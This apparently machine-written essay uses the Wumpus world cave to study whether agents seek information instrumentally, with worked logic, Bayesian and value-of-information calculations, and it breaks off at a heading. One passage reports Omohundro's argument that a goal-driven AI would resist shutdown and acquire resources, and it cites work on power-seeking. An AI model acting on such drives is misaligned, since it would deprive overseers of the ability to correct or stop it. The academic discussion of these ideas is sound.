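# The Wumpus world as a test of why agents seek information

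## The Wumpus world and the question it is used to ask

The Wumpus world is a small simulated cave that teachers and researchers in artificial intelligence use as an exercise in acting on incomplete information. The cave contains gold, a monster called the wumpus and a few bottomless pits. An agent, which here means any program that chooses actions, has to find the gold and carry it out. It senses only its own square and some traces of what lies in the squares next to it, and it dies if it walks into a pit or the living wumpus.

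An agent in this position spends much of its time gathering information. It may need the information for its current task, or expect it to help with tasks that nobody has set it yet. Or its designers may have built it to value learning for its own sake. These motives often produce the same behaviour, so we can learn little about which one an agent has by watching it explore. The cave is useful because it is small enough for us to calculate how much a given observation is worth for a given goal, and compare that with what the agent does.

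### The rules

The standard cave is a four-by-four grid of squares. The agent starts in a corner square, written (1,1), with the column first and the row second. Each square has neighbours to the north, south, east and west, and diagonals do not count.

The agent's percept is what it senses in its current square. Temple University's course notes on the Wumpus world list five components. A breeze means a neighbouring square contains a pit. A stench means the wumpus is in a neighbouring square or the agent's own. Glitter means the gold is in the agent's square. The agent feels a bump when it walks into a wall, and it hears a scream when the wumpus dies, wherever the agent is in the cave.

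The agent can turn left or right, go forward, grab or release an object, shoot, and, from the start square only, climb out. It has one arrow, which flies straight ahead until it hits the wumpus or a wall. A shot is also partly a test, because silence after it means the wumpus was not in the line of fire. The same notes contain this example, which also appears in many other courses.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
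|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | stench | | breeze | pit |
| Row 3 | wumpus | gold, stench, breeze | pit | breeze |
| Row 2 | stench | | breeze | |
| Row 1 | start | breeze | pit | breeze |

Other caves are randomly generated. In the version that San Diego State University teaches, every square except the start has a pit with probability 0.2, the wumpus is placed in a random square without a pit, and the gold can be anywhere. In about 21% of these caves, the gold is in a pit or surrounded by pits, so the best an agent can do is notice the danger and leave.

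Blair's lecture slides, *Tasks & Agent Types* (2018), give the usual scoring: +1000 for returning with the gold, -1000 for death, -1 per step and -10 for using the arrow. Every calculation in the following sections uses these scores, except that the one-point penalty applies only to moves between squares, not to turns, so that the arithmetic does not depend on which way the agent faces. An agent that climbs out without the gold loses only the points for its moves.

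### From a hunting game to a textbook exercise

The cave comes from *Hunt the Wumpus*, a text game that Gregory Yob wrote in 1973. Yob was tired of hide-and-seek games on square grids, so he placed his twenty caves at the corners of a dodecahedron. According to *A multi-agent adaptation of the rule-based Wumpus World game* (Perry and Sevil, 2022), the player had to kill a wumpus with five "crooked arrows" that could turn corners, and also faced two pits and two caves with bats that carried the player to a random place. Yob expected people to move carefully and shoot only once they knew where the wumpus was, but he later said that most of them didn't.

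Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist, proposed the game as an example for agents that reason by rules. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig took it up in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. The adaptation moved the cave to a square grid, dropped the bats, and left the agent one arrow that flies straight. The most important change for the present question, which Perry and Sevil point out, is that the agent's goal became finding the gold and getting out, and killing the wumpus became optional.

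In Temple University's version, unlike the standard one, the objective is to kill the wumpus, pick up the gold and climb out with it. An agent under those rules must locate the wumpus in every cave, so a stench in a far corner is useful information. Under the standard rules, an agent can ignore the wumpus whenever a safe path to the gold leads elsewhere, and the same stench may be of no use to it.

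The numbers differ too, and the effect can be large. University of Chicago's *The Wumpus World Environment*, a copy of the program code that accompanies the textbook, subtracts 10,000 points for death where the standard rule subtracts 1000. Suppose that a single step with a one-in-ten risk of death separates the agent from certain gold, and ignore the cost of moves. Under the standard rule the step is a good bet, with an expected score of 800. A check that settled beforehand whether the square was deadly would raise this to 900, because the agent could go home in the bad cases, so the check is worth 100 points. Under the harsher rule the step has an expected score of -100 and the agent does better to leave with nothing. The same check now raises its prospects from 0 to 900. One changed number in the scoring has made the same piece of information nine times as valuable. (The Chicago code also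 makes no extra charge for the arrow, so a shot fired purely as a test costs one point there and not ten.)

How the caves are generated also matters. Perry and Sevil's program for a single agent discards any cave in which the agent cannot reach the gold, which removes most of the reason to gather evidence about when to give up. They also tried telling the agent how many pits there were, so that it could treat every remaining square as safe once it had found them all. When the agent knows the number of pits, finding one on one side of the cave tells it something about squares on the other side, which would not happen if each square had its own independent chance of a pit. Perry and Sevil dropped this scheme because the agent sometimes inferred a pit where there was none, stopped counting too early and fell into a real one.

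*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) departs further from the textbook Wumpus world. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions partly for how much they reduce its uncertainty. The cave in this study has four pits, one wumpus and one gold square, and the agent only has to reach the gold. It carries nothing and does not go back, so knowing a safe way home has no value to it. Its readings are also noisy until it scans. This cave and the textbook cave pose related but different problems, which matters when comparing their results.

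### Ends, means and the convergence claim

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. In the Wumpus world, the scoring rule sets the final goal, so changing the rule, as the versions above do, gives the agent a different one. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. The agent scores no points for knowing where the pits are, but if its final goal is to get the gold, it has a reason to find out.

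Some instrumental goals seem to help with almost anything. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper on the subject, defines an action as instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and as convergently instrumental when it helps achieve a range of objectives. Instrumental convergence is the claim that convergently instrumental actions exist and that very different agents will therefore do similar things. The paper gives the example of video games, where staying alive helps both an agent that wants to finish the game and one that only wants to see new things.

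The claim goes back to the researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a short talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained the idea with a chess-playing robot. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so a robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to resist being switched off. By the same reasoning, it has a use for more space, time, energy and matter. It also has a reason to improve its algorithms or how fast it learns, since the improvement helps it in every later game.

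Omohundro's drives include understanding oneself and thinking better, but not learning about the outside world. Still, it is hard to see how an agent would benefit from learning faster if it had nothing to learn about.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took that step in 2012. In his version of the thesis, certain things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He counted better reasoning among these things and added that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means. But he noted that information has no instrumental value if it can never affect a decision, that gathering information takes time and effort, and that an agent with a trustworthy adviser may need little knowledge of its own. His example of an organism that stops benefiting from thinking is the sea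 squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, adds two further qualifications. First, convergence is a claim about most goals, not all, and the article suggests 90% of possible goals as a rough threshold. Second, an action has to be better than the available alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but if somebody else sells one for $400, buying the expensive ticket is not a good strategy for most people who want to go there. In the cave, therefore, an observation has to be better than the agent's other options, which include stepping forward at once and going home.

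The same article distinguishes a convergent strategy from a drive. People who board planes have bought tickets, but hardly anyone is fond of buying them. Likewise, an agent that cared only about making paperclips would estimate how many more paperclips a fact could bring it, and learn the fact if the gain justified the effort. Humans are different because evolution gave them curiosity as a motive in its own right, and programmers can give agents a similar motive. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a software demonstration of general learning agents, describes "knowledge-seeking agents" whose whole reward comes from learning about their environment, in one version from becoming more certain of what it is like. Such an agent would have no use for the gold and would keep mapping the cave after a gold-seeking agent had left.

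Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems establish it. The Wumpus world can help examine a much more modest question: for how many final goals is an observation worth making? Even if the answer were "many", it would not answer Thorstad's objections, because it would concern only information, and only in a cave.

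### Why the hazards have to be hidden

An agent with a complete map of the example cave can reach the gold in three moves, by way of (1,2) and (2,2), and return in three more, for a score of 994. Nothing it could sense along the way would improve that plan. The same would be true if its goal were to kill the wumpus or visit every safe square, because an observation that adds nothing to what the agent knows cannot change what it does. A fully visible grid can be used to test other candidates for convergence, such as staying alive, but the value of information there is zero whatever the goal.

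Now suppose the agent has no map. It steps from the start to (1,2), where it senses a stench and no breeze. The wumpus must be in (1,3) or (2,2), with equal probability, so entering either square carries a one-in-two risk of death. But the agent can also walk back through the start to (2,1). It finds no stench there, so the wumpus can't be in (2,2), and the lack of a breeze in (1,2) has already shown that (2,2) has no pit. The agent can now safely go through (2,2), and if it tries (2,3) next, it gets the gold and leaves with 992 points.

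The retreat to (2,1) took two moves and brought the agent no closer to the gold, so an agent with a map would never have made it. The agent went there for what it would sense, which makes the retreat an epistemic action, one chosen for what it reveals rather than for how it changes the world. The retreat was rational even though (2,2) turned out to be safe and an agent that gambled on entering it would have scored 994. Russell and Norvig (1995) insist in *Artificial Intelligence* that rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived, so a pedestrian killed by a freak accident was not irrational to cross the street. The retreat lowered the agent's score by two points but avoided an even chance of losing a thousand.

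The hazards in the cave are hidden, the percepts reach only one square, and a mistake is final, so an agent often has to make extra moves to get information, and often should. (The next section explains how to work out where the hazards are.) But the example shows only that one observation is worth the extra moves for an agent with one final goal. An agent that wanted only to leave the cave would have had no reason to go to (2,1) or anywhere else. One has to vary the goal and keep the rest of the situation fixed to learn whether agents with different goals converge on seeking information. Testing an agent's motive requires cases where an observation doesn't help with the task, to see whether the agent makes it anyway.

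### What researchers have and have not studied

No published study appears to test instrumental convergence in the Wumpus world. An earlier search found none that uses the cave by name, and a second check, with one web search and one preprint search for the two terms together, also found none as of October 2026. The second check used no other wordings, so it could have missed a study that describes a similar cave under another name. GreaterWrong's long index of posts on instrumental convergence includes several toy models and a gridworld, but no title mentions the Wumpus world. Perry and Sevil's review of work on the cave covers simulators, teaching, logic programming and learning from human advice, but not instrumental convergence.

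The evidence therefore has to come from work with other aims. Much of it comes from logic, which uses the cave to test reasoning. *Logical Agents I*, a set of University of Washington course slides, introduces the cave with the point that inferring hidden aspects of the current state is crucial when an agent can observe only part of its surroundings. In *A FLUX Agent for the Wumpus World*, Thielscher used a logic-based programming method to build an agent for the cave, then measured its performance and how well the program scales. This work shows how an agent can use information, usually with a fixed goal. Decision theory adds a way to calculate what an observation is worth, and active inference adds agents whose objective directly rewards learning.

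Tests of language models come closest to distinguishing present tasks from later ones, though they don't use the Wumpus world. *MISR* (2024), a set of evaluations of how language-model agents reason about themselves and their situation, includes two exploration tasks in a Linux environment. In one, the agent receives its questions first and then searches for the answers. In the other, it explores freely, knowing only that questions will follow. An agent that explores well in the second task is gathering information before it knows what the information is for, but because it has been told to explore, the task doesn't show whether it would have done so unprompted.

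## Working out where the hazards are

An agent in the cave has to use breezes and stenches to infer where the pits and the wumpus are. Sometimes it can prove that a square is safe or deadly. At other times it can only calculate the probability of each, which also depends on how the generator places the hazards.

### What the agent can prove

A square is breezy if at least one of its neighbours contains a pit, and not otherwise. National University of Singapore's *Logical Agents* (2004), a set of lecture slides, writes this rule as a logical equivalence for each square. For the first two squares the agent visits, it reads:

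Breeze(1,1) ⇔ Pit(1,2) ∨ Pit(2,1)

Breeze(2,1) ⇔ Pit(1,1) ∨ Pit(2,2) ∨ Pit(3,1)

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", and ∨ means "or", including cases where more than one part is true. Each equivalence combines two rules that Temple University's notes state separately. The causal rule, from hazard to percept, is that a pit makes its neighbouring squares breezy, so a square without a breeze has no pits next to it. The diagnostic rule, from percept to hazard, is that a breeze means at least one neighbouring square contains a pit. An agent with only the causal rule could identify squares without pits, but it could never conclude that any square contained one.

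*World Models*, a set of course notes, applies these rules to the example cave step by step. The agent starts facing (2,1), so it goes there first.

| Square | Percept | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | nothing | (1,2) and (2,1) are safe |
| (2,1) | breeze, no stench | there is a pit in (2,2), (3,1) or both, and no wumpus in either |
| (1,2) | stench, no breeze | the wumpus is in (1,3), there is a pit in (3,1), and (2,2) is safe |
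| (2,2) | nothing | (2,3) and (3,2) are safe |
| (2,3) | glitter, stench, breeze | the gold is here |

The third row needs the most reasoning. As in the previous section, the wumpus must be in (1,3) because the agent smelled it in (1,2) but not in (2,1). The lack of a breeze in (1,2) rules out a pit in (2,2), so the breeze in (2,1) must come from a pit in (3,1). The agent has located this pit using a reading from (1,2), which isn't next to it.

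When the agent stood in (2,1), the gold was two moves away through (2,2). The agent instead took a four-move route back through the start because it could prove that (1,2) was safe but could not yet prove that (2,2) was. Like the retreat in the earlier example, the visit to (1,2) was an epistemic action, useful for what it revealed.

We can check these conclusions by listing all the possible layouts and crossing out those that contradict the percepts. A statement is proved if it is true in every layout that remains. Chiarandini's *Lecture 4 Uncertainty* does this for the moment when the agent has just felt the breeze in (2,1). It considers only pits in (1,2), (2,2) and (3,1), so there are eight layouts. Three fit the percepts, and San Diego State University's slides also count three. None of the three has a pit in (1,2), so that square is safe. But two have a pit in (2,2), so the agent can't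 prove that (2,2) is safe.

*Knowledge and Logic Exercise*, a textbook problem, has students repeat the check after the visit to (1,2), this time for (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). The three squares can hold pits in eight combinations, and the wumpus can be in any of them or somewhere else. That makes 32 possible worlds, only one of which fits all the percepts.

### Where proof runs out

Suppose the agent feels a breeze in both (1,2) and (2,1), and smells nothing. It has visited every square it can prove safe. The remaining squares within reach are (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), and any of them might contain a pit. Logic alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

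Ljunglöf (2013) uses probability to work through this case in *Uncertainty*, a set of slides based on Russell and Norvig's. Each square other than the start has an independent 0.2 chance of containing a pit. The probability of a layout of the three squares is the product of 0.2 for each square with a pit and 0.8 for each square without one. Five of the eight layouts can explain both breezes.

| Pits in | Calculation | Probability before the percepts |
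|---|---|---|
| (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.008 |
| (1,3) and (2,2) | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.032 |
| (2,2) and (3,1) | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.032 |
| (1,3) and (3,1) | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.032 |
| (2,2) only | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Total | | 0.232 |

To find the probability of a pit in a given square, we add up the probabilities of the layouts that have one there and divide by the total. The four layouts with a pit in (2,2) add up to 0.2, so the probability of a pit there is 0.2/0.232, or about 0.86. The three with a pit in (1,3) add up to 0.072, which gives 0.072/0.232, or about 0.31. By symmetry, the probability for (3,1) is also about 0.31.

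The middle square, (2,2), is much more dangerous because a single pit there would explain both breezes. If (2,2) has no pit, then (1,3) and (3,1) must both have one, which is much less likely.

Michigan Tech's *Details of the wumpus world calculations* (2020), a class handout, groups the same terms differently. It first assumes a pit in (1,3) and adds up the probabilities of the arrangements of the other two squares that fit, which gives 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. It then assumes no pit there, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing 0.072 by the sum of the two results again gives 0.31.

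The calculation leaves out ten other unvisited squares. Including them would increase the number of layouts from eight to 8,192 but give the same result. A second handout, Michigan Tech's *The Wumpus World* (2020), gives the reasons line by line. Once we fix the contents of (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), nothing farther away can affect whether (1,2) and (2,1) are breezy. And because the pits are independent, the probabilities of all the ways to fill the distant squares add up to 1, whatever is in the three near ones. The size of the cave therefore makes no difference, and these two breezes would also produce 0.86 and 0.31 on the three-by-three grid that Simon Fraser University uses in a similar exercise.

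An agent can sometimes get out of a dead end without using probabilities. In Chiarandini's example, an agent smells the wumpus in the start square, so the wumpus must be in (1,2) or (2,1). The agent can shoot straight ahead, which kills the wumpus if it is there. Either way, the wumpus can't then kill the agent in the square ahead.

### Belief and how percepts change it

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over the possible layouts of the cave. Before the first percept, the belief about pits covers 32,768 layouts, since each of the fifteen squares other than the start may or may not have one. The agent updates the belief after each percept using Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the old probability of layout s, and o is the percept, the new probability is:

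b′(s) = Pr(o | s) × b(s) / Σ Pr(o | s′) × b(s′)

Here Pr(o | s) is the probability of receiving that percept if the layout is s, and the sum in the denominator runs over all layouts s′, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the standard cave, the percept is either certain or impossible given the layout, so Visser (2011), in *Probabilistic Robotics, BAIPR6, Fall 2011 Partial Exam*, describes Pr(o | s) as a filter with a value of 1 or 0. The agent deletes the layouts that don't fit the percept and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

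The same procedure works for a single object in an unknown place. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to track objects that an agent has to find in a simulated six-by-six room. Once the agent has seen enough of the walls to know where the room is, it assigns equal probability to every square where the object could be. Each later observation rules out some squares, and the agent rescales the probabilities of the rest.

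Here are the pit probabilities as the agent in the cave receives its percepts one at a time. The last two rows are alternatives.

| What the agent has sensed | (1,3) | (2,2) | (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breeze in (1,1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Then a breeze in (2,1) | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Then a breeze in (1,2) | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Or no breeze in (1,2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first breeze, (2,2) and (3,1) were equally likely to contain a pit. The second breeze makes (3,1) less likely to contain one, because a pit in (2,2) is now a much better explanation for both breezes. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), which tests exploration in a version of the cave, makes the general point that information from one location can raise or lower the probability of hazards in others. The agent's actions have entirely predictable effects, but it still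 needs probabilities because the layout is random.

These probabilities describe what the agent knows. The example cave always had a pit in (3,1), but the agent's probability for it rose from 0.20 to 0.56 and then to 1. Two agents in the same cave can rightly hold different beliefs if they have visited different squares.

### Why one reading is rarely enough

A breeze has no direction, so an agent that enters a square in the middle of the cave and feels one usually has three unvisited neighbours to suspect. More than one may contain a pit. The agent can identify the pit from that breeze alone only if it has already cleared all the other neighbours. Even at the end of the walk through the example cave, the breeze in (2,3) could come from (2,4), (3,3) or both, and each has a 0.56 probability of containing a pit. The agent never finds out which, but it doesn't need to, because it has the gold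 and knows a safe way home.

Another reading helps only if its result could differ between the layouts that are still possible. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes a simplified cave with one wumpus in (2,3) or (3,2) and another in (3,4) or (4,3), which makes four possible worlds. According to the paper, the agent may need measurements from several places, because a stench doesn't reveal which neighbouring square it comes from. The square (2,2) is next to both (2,3) and (3,2), so it has a stench in all four worlds, and the agent learns nothing by smelling it there. The square (1,3) is next to (2,3) but not (3,2), so one reading there shows which square the first wumpus is in.

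Noise makes the hazards harder to locate. In *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021), a study of pointing as a form of communication, a hunter has to find a wumpus that is in one of three squares, numbered (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) here. The hunter smells a stench with probability 0.85 in a square next to the wumpus and 0.15 in any other. The update rule is the same, but Pr(o | s) for a stench is now 0.85 or 0.15, so a single percept can't rule out any layout.

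Suppose all three squares are equally likely at first and each reading has its own independent error. A stench in (1,2) gives (1,3) and (2,2) a probability of 0.46 each and leaves 0.08 for (3,1). A second stench there would reduce (3,1) to about 0.02, but no number of readings in (1,2) could distinguish (1,3) from (2,2), because (1,2) is next to both. If the hunter instead goes to (2,1) and smells a stench there, (2,2) rises to 0.74 and the other two are at 0.13 each. Under the standard rules, checking the same square again for a breeze or a stench is pointless, because the pits and the wumpus don't move and the result is always the same.

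### Common errors

It is easy to confuse a square that the agent can't prove safe with one that it has proved deadly. After the breeze in (2,1), a cautious agent is right to stay out of (2,2). But if it marks the square as dangerous and never reconsiders, it will get stuck in the example cave after visiting (1,2). It will know that the wumpus is in (1,3) and will still refuse to enter (2,2), so it will go home with a score of -4 instead of 992. The agent has to check the status of every unvisited square again after each new percept. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) tests an agent that does this in larger caves, some with several pits and wumpuses. The agent uses its current belief to find which squares are certainly safe and which may contain the gold, then heads for the nearest possible gold square along a safe path. (Programs that automate this kind of inference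 come up again later.)

Another error is to treat the wumpus like a pit. There is only one wumpus, so its probabilities across the squares must add up to 1, and ruling out one square makes the others more likely. Suppose the generator is equally likely to put it in any of the fifteen squares other than the start. When the agent smells nothing in (1,1), it can rule out two squares, and the probability for each of the other thirteen rises from 1/15 to 1/13. By contrast, feeling no breeze in (1,1) doesn't change the chance of a pit in the far corner.

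The difference is larger when the agent has two positive readings. Breezes in (1,2) and (2,1) make a pit in (2,2) only 86% likely, because two separate pits could also have caused them. Stenches in the same two squares prove that the wumpus is in (2,2), since no other unvisited square is next to both. An agent that used the pit formula for the wumpus would be needlessly uncertain about the wumpus's location.

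The agent can also go wrong by assuming the wrong rule for how the cave is generated. An exercise from the University of Cambridge gives each square a 0.3 chance of a pit. Brown University's *Project 3* scatters fixed numbers of pits and wumpuses, and the cave in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* always has four pits. Visser asks his students to redo the calculation for a cave where one-fifth of the squares other than the start have pits. The standard grid then has exactly three pits, so the pits are no longer independent.

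The table shows how much this matters when the agent feels breezes in (1,2) and (2,1). All rows are for a four-by-four cave and ignore the wumpus and the gold.

| Assumption about pits | Pit in (2,2) | Pit in (1,3), and likewise (3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each square has a 0.2 chance | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Each square has a 0.3 chance | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Exactly three pits | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Exactly four pits | 0.83 | 0.38 |
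| All five layouts of the near squares equally likely | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With a fixed number of pits, we can no longer ignore the distant squares. To get the figures for three pits, we have to count the ways to place the remaining pits among the ten squares farther away. There is one way if the near squares contain all three pits, ten ways if they contain two, and 45 if they contain only one. The breezes also change the probabilities for the distant squares. The probability of a pit in (4,4) is 0.16, compared with 0.20 if the pits were independent.

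Perry and Sevil's generator discards caves with unreachable gold, which also changes what the agent should believe about where the pits are. If the agent has found no gold in its first three squares, it can rule out pits in all of (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), because together they would block every route to the gold.

The last row of the table shows the risks an agent would calculate if it treated all the surviving layouts as equally likely. All five assumptions make (2,2) the worst choice, so an agent that only needs to rank the squares could use any of them. But an agent also has to decide whether to enter any square. Suppose it knew that the gold was just past (1,3), with no further danger, and ignored the points lost by moving. With a 0.31 risk of death, entering has an expected score of about 380, so the agent should go. If it believed the risk was 0.60, it would expect to lose 200 points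 and would leave without the gold.

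## Calculating what an observation is worth

In the last example, an agent with a 0.31 risk of meeting a pit in (1,3) should go in, with an expected score of about 380. If it could find out about the pit first, it would go home when there was one and expect about 690, so the information is worth about 310 points. Since each move lowers the score by one point, the agent should be willing to walk a long way to get it.

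If the risk were 0.60, an agent without the answer would leave with nothing, and the answer would raise its expected score from 0 to 400 points. In general, when the risk is p, the answer is worth 1000p points if p is at most one half and 1000(1 − p) points if p is higher. Its value peaks at 500 points when p is one half, because without the answer the agent would have no preference between going in and leaving. The value falls to zero when p is 0 or 1, because the agent already knows the answer.

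### A decision problem with a hidden state

The agent above makes a single choice. On a longer walk, one reading may affect many later choices, including where to take the next reading, so the calculation has to cover the whole sequence of choices. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. According to *Agent Design Space*, a world is partially observable if the agent doesn't directly observe its state, which happens when many states can produce the same stimuli. A breeze with three possible sources is an example.

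*On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, an essay with computer experiments, describes a model with states s, actions a and observations o. Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a changes the state from s to s′, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and Pr(o | s) is the percept probability used in Bayes' rule. In the cave, the state includes the layout, the agent's position, whether the agent and the wumpus are alive, and whether the agent still has its arrow. The rewards are the points gained or lost.

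The agent doesn't know the state, so it has to choose using its belief, b. The value of a belief is the expected score from that point on if the agent always chooses as well as it can:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) × R(s, a) + Σ Pr(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

The first sum runs over the states and gives the points the agent expects to score immediately. The second runs over the percepts it might receive next, and b′ is its updated belief after each one. The agent doesn't need any other record of its walk, because the belief contains everything in its history that matters for the future.

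Observations get their value from the second sum, because each percept leads to a different belief and the agent can choose a different action for each belief.

The essay distinguishes POMDPs in which the agent's senses are noisy from those in which it sees its surroundings well but doesn't know some fixed fact that affects what it should do. The standard cave is the second kind. The agent always knows which square it is in but not the full layout of the cave, and it can learn more of the layout only from certain squares.

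### The value of information at a fork

Ronald Howard, a pioneer of operations research, proposed in 1966 to measure information by what a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. He imagined buying the answer from a clairvoyant. If E(a) is the expected score of act a, and E(a | o) is its expected score once the agent has observed o, the value of information is:

Σ Pr(o) × max over a of E(a | o) − max over a of E(a)

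The value of an observation is the expected score of an agent that observes before choosing, minus the expected score of an agent that chooses without observing. Subtracting the points the agent loses by making the observation gives the net value.

Suppose the agent has reached a fork. There is a pit in either square A or square B, with equal probability, and the agent can reach the gold through either. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.5 × 1000 − 0.5 × 1000 = 0, which is no better than leaving. But two moves away is a safe square that borders A and no other square that might contain a pit. If the agent feels a breeze there, the pit is in A. If it doesn't, the pit is in B. The agent then takes the safe way to the gold, so its expected score is 1000 before the cost of the detour. The value of information is 1000 − 0 = 1000, and the four moves there and back leave 996. (All these figures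 leave out the moves that the plans have in common.)

If the agent's only goal is to leave the cave, it will leave no matter what it senses, so the value of information is zero and the detour lowers its score by four points. The next table changes one feature of the fork at a time.

| Situation | Best score without the reading | Score with the reading | Value of information | Gain after a four-move detour |
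|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit equally likely in A or B | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 996 |
| Pit in A with probability 0.1, otherwise in B | 800 | 1000 | 200 | 196 |
| Pit in A with probability 0.001, otherwise in B | 998 | 1000 | 2 | -2 |
| Equally likely, but the reading is wrong 15% of the time | 0 | 700 | 700 | 696 |
| Equally likely, and the goal is to leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | -4 |

In the third row, even an agent that values the gold highly should skip the reading. It isn't certain where the pit is, but the expected benefit of finding out is smaller than the penalty for the walk. An experimenter can build on the second and third rows by varying the probability and predicting the value at which a gold seeker should stop making the detour.

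Howard's main complaint about Shannon's information theory was that it treats two equally random processes alike even when their economic consequences are very different. The agent at the fork is missing one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and that bit is worth 1000 points. Learning which of four equally likely squares in a distant corner contains the wumpus would give the agent two bits, but they are worth nothing if it never has to go near the corner. An agent that always sought the observation with the most bits would go to the corner first.

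*Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) points out that subtracting one expected value from the other only approximates the value of information. The result is inexact when paying for the information changes how much further gains matter to the buyer, as a large payment would for a person with little money. In the cave, the agent maximises points and gives up points to observe, so the difference is exact.

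### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

No value of information in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for any agent that maximises expected score and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives a short version of the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

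For each result o and act a, let g(o, a) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected score of the act given that result. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one act for all results, so the best it can expect is the maximum over a of Σ g(o, a). An agent that looks can pick the best act for each result separately, so it expects Σ max g(o, a). Let a* be the best single act. For every result, the best act for that result scores at least as much as a* does. Adding this up over all the results gives:

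Σ max g(o, a) ≥ max Σ g(o, a)

The two sides are equal only if a* is still a best act after every possible result. This confirms Bostrom's remark that information is worthless if it can't change a decision. *Value-of-Information* also gives this as a rule.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the proof to taxation. Suppose a government wants to maximise the country's total net income. It can apply one tax regime everywhere or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't do worse, because the government can still choose the same regime for every state. The states of the country correspond to the possible results of the observation.

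The theorem concerns expected scores, so a free observation can still turn out badly. An agent that follows the faulty reading in the table falls into the pit 15% of the time, and in some of those cases it would have guessed correctly without the reading. The reading still raises the agent's expected score from 0 to 700.

The proof relies on several assumptions, and each can fail. One is that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms's example comes from a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. In the cave, stepping into a square reliably shows whether it contains a pit, but if there is one, the agent dies and can't use the information.

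The agent also has to be sure it will use the result properly. At the fork, an agent that expected to confuse a breeze with no breeze more than half the time would do better to guess. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that we have good reasons to be uncertain about how we will update, and that this uncertainty can make it rational to refuse free and relevant information. The objection applies to any program that only approximates Bayes' rule.

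Another assumption is that the possible observations are mutually exclusive and that the agent can tell which one it has made. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 possible positions for its hand and no markings. When the hand points to 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so looking makes an even number seem more likely whenever the number is odd, and vice versa. Suppose you can bet 60 cents on either odd or even, and a winning bet returns a dollar. Without looking, you would refuse both bets. After looking, you would think one of them had a two-thirds chance of winning, take it, and certainly lose. Ahmed and Salow concede that this account of perception is controversial. Das reaches a similar conclusion in *The Value of Biased Information*, starting from the view that evidence can settle facts about the outside world. The problem does not arise in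 the standard cave, because the agent always knows whether there is a breeze.

Some failures come from a different theory of rational choice. Ahmed and Salow's second example is a lottery with tickets numbered from 1 to 100. In the first decision, many people prefer an option that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 to one that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. In the second, both options also pay $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, and these people prefer the one that guarantees a million. Suppose they can learn, before choosing, whether the winning number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each decision pay the same. Otherwise, both decisions offer the same pair of prizes, so a consistent person will choose the same way in both. In at least one decision, that goes against their earlier preference, which gives them a reason not to look. An agent that maximises expected score can't have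 this pair of preferences.

Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. In his example, an opaque box contains a million dollars only if a good predictor foresaw that you would leave behind a second box containing $1000. Suppose you may peek into the opaque box first, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who peek. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to peek, because whatever she saw, she would then take both boxes, and that would be evidence that the million isn't there. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for some agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be single probabilities.

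Finally, information is guaranteed not to hurt only when the agent is alone. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) contrasts a single decision maker, who can never benefit from adding noise to an observation, with players in a game, who can be hurt by additional information. Unlike the pits, a rival hunter might respond to what the agent knows.

An ideal agent alone in the standard cave therefore has no reason to skip a reading except the moves required and the risk of reaching the square where the agent can take it.

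### Information and control

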